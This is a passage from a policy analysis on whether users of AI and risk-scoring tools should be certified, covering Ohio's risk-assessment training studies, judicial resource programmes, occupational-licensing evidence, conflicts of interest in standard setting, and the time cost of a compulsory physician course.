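Ohio's system is the closest precedent, because the tool itself makes predictions. The Ohio Revised Code's *Single validated risk assessment tool* (2011) requires courts, probation departments, prisons and the parole board to use one tool for adult offenders. A state-certified trainer must train and certify every employee who uses it. The state chose the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a set of questionnaires developed by the University of Cincinnati. The longest has 35 items and takes up to an hour, while the pretrial version has seven.

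The University of Cincinnati Corrections Institute trains users in two days. They practise interviewing and scoring, learn to plan a person's supervision, and then take a certification test. West Virginia's *User and Trainer Certification Policy* requires users of a similar instrument to score 75% on both a knowledge exam and a rating exam. Their total risk score for the practice case must also be within three points of the correct answer. Those who fail get one retake.

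The best evidence that training helps comes from Flores, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting Outcome With the Level of Service Inventory-Revisited*. They studied 2,030 offenders whom staff at nine residential facilities had scored on another questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. Some facilities had given their staff formal training and others had not. The researchers then checked which offenders later went to prison. Lowenkamp, Latessa and Holsinger (2004) give the correlations between score and imprisonment:

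| Facilities | Correlation | Range across facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Formal training | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| No formal training | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Three or more years using the tool | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.30 |
| Less than three years | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |

If half of all offenders later went to prison and the tool divided offenders into a high-risk half and a low-risk half, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that about 60% of the high-risk half and 40% of the low-risk half went to prison. With a correlation of 0.08, the figures would be 54% and 46%, close to the 50% expected in each half if the tool sorted offenders at random.

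The difference is large in relative terms, but the ranges overlap, and training may not have caused it. Nobody assigned the facilities to train their staff, and those that trained staff may have been better run or have used the tool for longer. Because the study compared training with no training, it can't show whether a certificate adds anything to a course.

*A Reliability Study of the Indiana Risk Assessment System* (Manchak, Petrich and Willoughby, 2019) tested 546 certified or authorised users of Indiana's version of the Ohio tools. Each user scored up to three written cases, and the researchers compared the results with reference scores from experienced raters. On the main adult questionnaire, 93% of users showed good or excellent agreement with the reference scores. The conditions were easy, because the cases contained all the necessary information and the researchers encouraged people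 to consult the manual. The study also had no uncertified group for comparison.

Results were worse on a questionnaire for people leaving prison, which has a maximum of 45 points. Users scored one case almost six points too low on average, an error that Manchak and colleagues say could put a person in the wrong risk category. Years of experience made almost no difference to accuracy on the main adult tool. One possible reason is a lack of feedback, since about three-quarters of its users said no supervisor reviewed their assessments.

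Results from ordinary casework are less favourable. In Kennealy (2018), *Are Pretrial Services Officers Reliable in Rating Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools?*, supervisors rescored 103 defendants whom 21 officers had assessed with the Ohio pretrial tool. Supervisors and officers agreed on the risk category in 83.3% of cases, so for about one defendant in six the category depended on who did the scoring. Actual disagreement may be higher, because the supervisors worked partly from the officers' interview notes.

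Even if the Ohio certificate works well, it teaches people to produce a score from an interview and a file, whereas a judge receives the finished score and has to decide what it means for bail or a sentence. The two-day outline does not cover that decision. Training staff may well make the scores a judge receives more accurate, but it cannot teach her the rearrest rate that a label represents. Many medical AI tools have no equivalent of the Ohio scorer, because the software reads the scan directly.

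### Judges as a resource for other judges

The Advanced Science and Technology Adjudication Resource Center (ASTAR), an American programme from the 2000s, taught judges subjects such as genetics and forensic science. It designated those who completed the programme as resource judges, who could help colleagues with scientific questions. Judges without the designation kept all their powers and cases.

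A scheme like ASTAR for risk scores would avoid most objections about judicial independence, and a court would need to train only a few people. But a judge who confidently misreads a score would see no reason to ask for help. There seems to be no published study of whether ASTAR judges, or the colleagues they advised, made better rulings.

### What AI tools lack

The two precedents with the best evidence, the MU-2 rule and the training of risk assessors, both involved a tool that stayed much the same from year to year. Aviation also had simulators and a regulator that could ground a pilot. Those conditions are only partly present for AI:

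| Tool | Does it stay the same? | Does the user learn of mistakes? | Can she practise safely? | Who enforces the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MU-2 aircraft | Yes | Often at once | Yes, in training devices and supervised flights | The FAA |
| Mammography | Mostly | Yes for positive readings, later for missed cancers | Yes, on old scans | Federal and state inspectors |
| Ohio risk questionnaires | Mostly | Rarely | Yes, on written cases | The state |
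| AI scan reader | Until the next update | As in mammography, if the hospital keeps records | Yes, on old scans | Usually only the hospital |
| Medical chatbot | No, and it may change without notice | Rarely | Only on a small sample of possible questions | Usually nobody |
| Risk score, as read by a judge | Mostly | Almost never for people she jails | Yes, on written cases | Usually nobody |

An AI scan reader comes closest to meeting the conditions. Its task is narrow, hospitals have thousands of old scans with known diagnoses, and mammography already has an inspection system that regulators could extend. Simulation is particularly valuable for failures too rare or dangerous to practise on the job. MU-2 pilots, for example, learn what to do if an engine fails after take-off and the aircraft cannot climb, but this training is allowed only in a classroom or training device. Planting errors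 on old scans would serve the same purpose.

Certificates like these suit chatbots least, because nobody can list all the ways a chatbot might mislead a doctor, whereas an instructor can list the main ways an engine fails.

### What licensing does to prices, supply and quality

Licensing, which makes a qualification compulsory, can improve quality by keeping out incompetent workers, but it also reduces competition. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2013) found that 29% of American workers needed a government licence, and that licensed workers earned about 18% more than comparable unlicensed workers. Government certification, which does not bar uncertified workers from the job, had a much smaller effect on pay.

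Licensed workers could earn more because they are more skilled, so later studies also looked at supply and consumers. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, estimated that licensing reduces the number of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations that some states license and others do not. Customers valued licensed workers more, which made up for about 80% of the higher prices. But when the study counted the time workers spent qualifying, it found that licensing reduced an occupation's total value to workers and customers by about 12%.

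The evidence from health care is mixed. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that tighter restrictions on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, and found no sign that they reduced infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that licensing American midwives in the early twentieth century cut maternal deaths by 6% to 7%. Many midwives at that time had little formal training, so even a basic standard could prevent dangerous practice.

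Doctors without an AI certificate could still practise medicine under their existing licence, so requiring one would mainly reduce the number of doctors who use the tools. The burden would probably fall hardest on small and rural practices, where nobody can cover for a doctor who is away on a course. An AI second opinion may also be most useful in those practices, because specialists are hard to reach.

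### Who writes the standard

People who already work in a profession often control the rules for entering it. In North Carolina, a dental board run mostly by practising dentists told competitors who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it. Similarly, if radiologists set the certificate examination for AI scan-reading software, they could make it too hard for family doctors and nurses to pass, and so keep them from using a tool that lets them do some of the radiologists' work.

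Training providers also have financial interests. The University of Cincinnati owns the copyright in the Ohio tools and the training programme. The tools are free, but agencies must have training before they use them, and the institute's online courses cost from $250 to $4,000 per person. Its staff also ran the Indiana study, in which they recommended refresher training once or twice a year, although users of the main adult tool were close to neutral on whether they needed more training. The recommendation may be sound, but a state should get advice on refresher training from someone who does not sell the courses.

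A manufacturer can do more harm, because it may be the only party that knows how its product fails. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots needed for the 737 MAX. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, they misled the group about the speed range in which part of the flight controls could operate. Boeing's agreement with the department describes the resulting training decision as "fraudulently obtained". The same part of the flight controls later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

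An AI company would be similarly tempted to hide known failures, since a long list of them would lengthen the training course and make the product less attractive. Examiners would therefore need the right to test the system themselves, and developers who hide failures would need to face penalties.

### The hours a compulsory course would take

The United States had 1,062,205 licensed physicians in 2022, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards. The estimates below assume that all of them take part and that a full-time doctor works 2,000 hours a year. The eight hours for the course come from the mammography rule, and the 12 hours for the examination are the earlier estimate of the time needed to read 400 scans with 20 planted errors.

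| Requirement | Hours per doctor | Total hours | Equivalent in full-time doctors for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short online course | 5 | 5.3 million | 2,700 |
| Course for one tool | 8 | 8.5 million | 4,200 |
| Course and examination with planted errors | 20 | 21.2 million | 10,600 |
| Two-hour refresher, every year | 2 | 2.1 million | 1,100 |

The totals would be lower if only doctors who use AI took part, and higher if doctors needed a separate certificate for each tool. They leave out the cost of writing the courses, preparing for the examination and retaking it. If the course counted towards doctors' required continuing education, it would mostly replace other courses and take little extra time from patients.

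The eight-hour course takes 0.4% of a doctor's working year. If her time is worth $150 an hour, the course costs $1,200. If preventing one serious injury is worth $100,000, the course would pay for itself by preventing one for every 83 doctors who took it. Adding the examination raises the cost to $3,000 per doctor and the threshold to one injury for every 33 doctors.

The examination takes up 12 of the 20 hours, so it has to prevent more harm than the course does to be as worthwhile per hour. It could do so in a field such as breast screening, where one doctor reads thousands of scans a year with the same tool. It is much less likely to do so for a doctor who occasionally asks a chatbot about drug doses.
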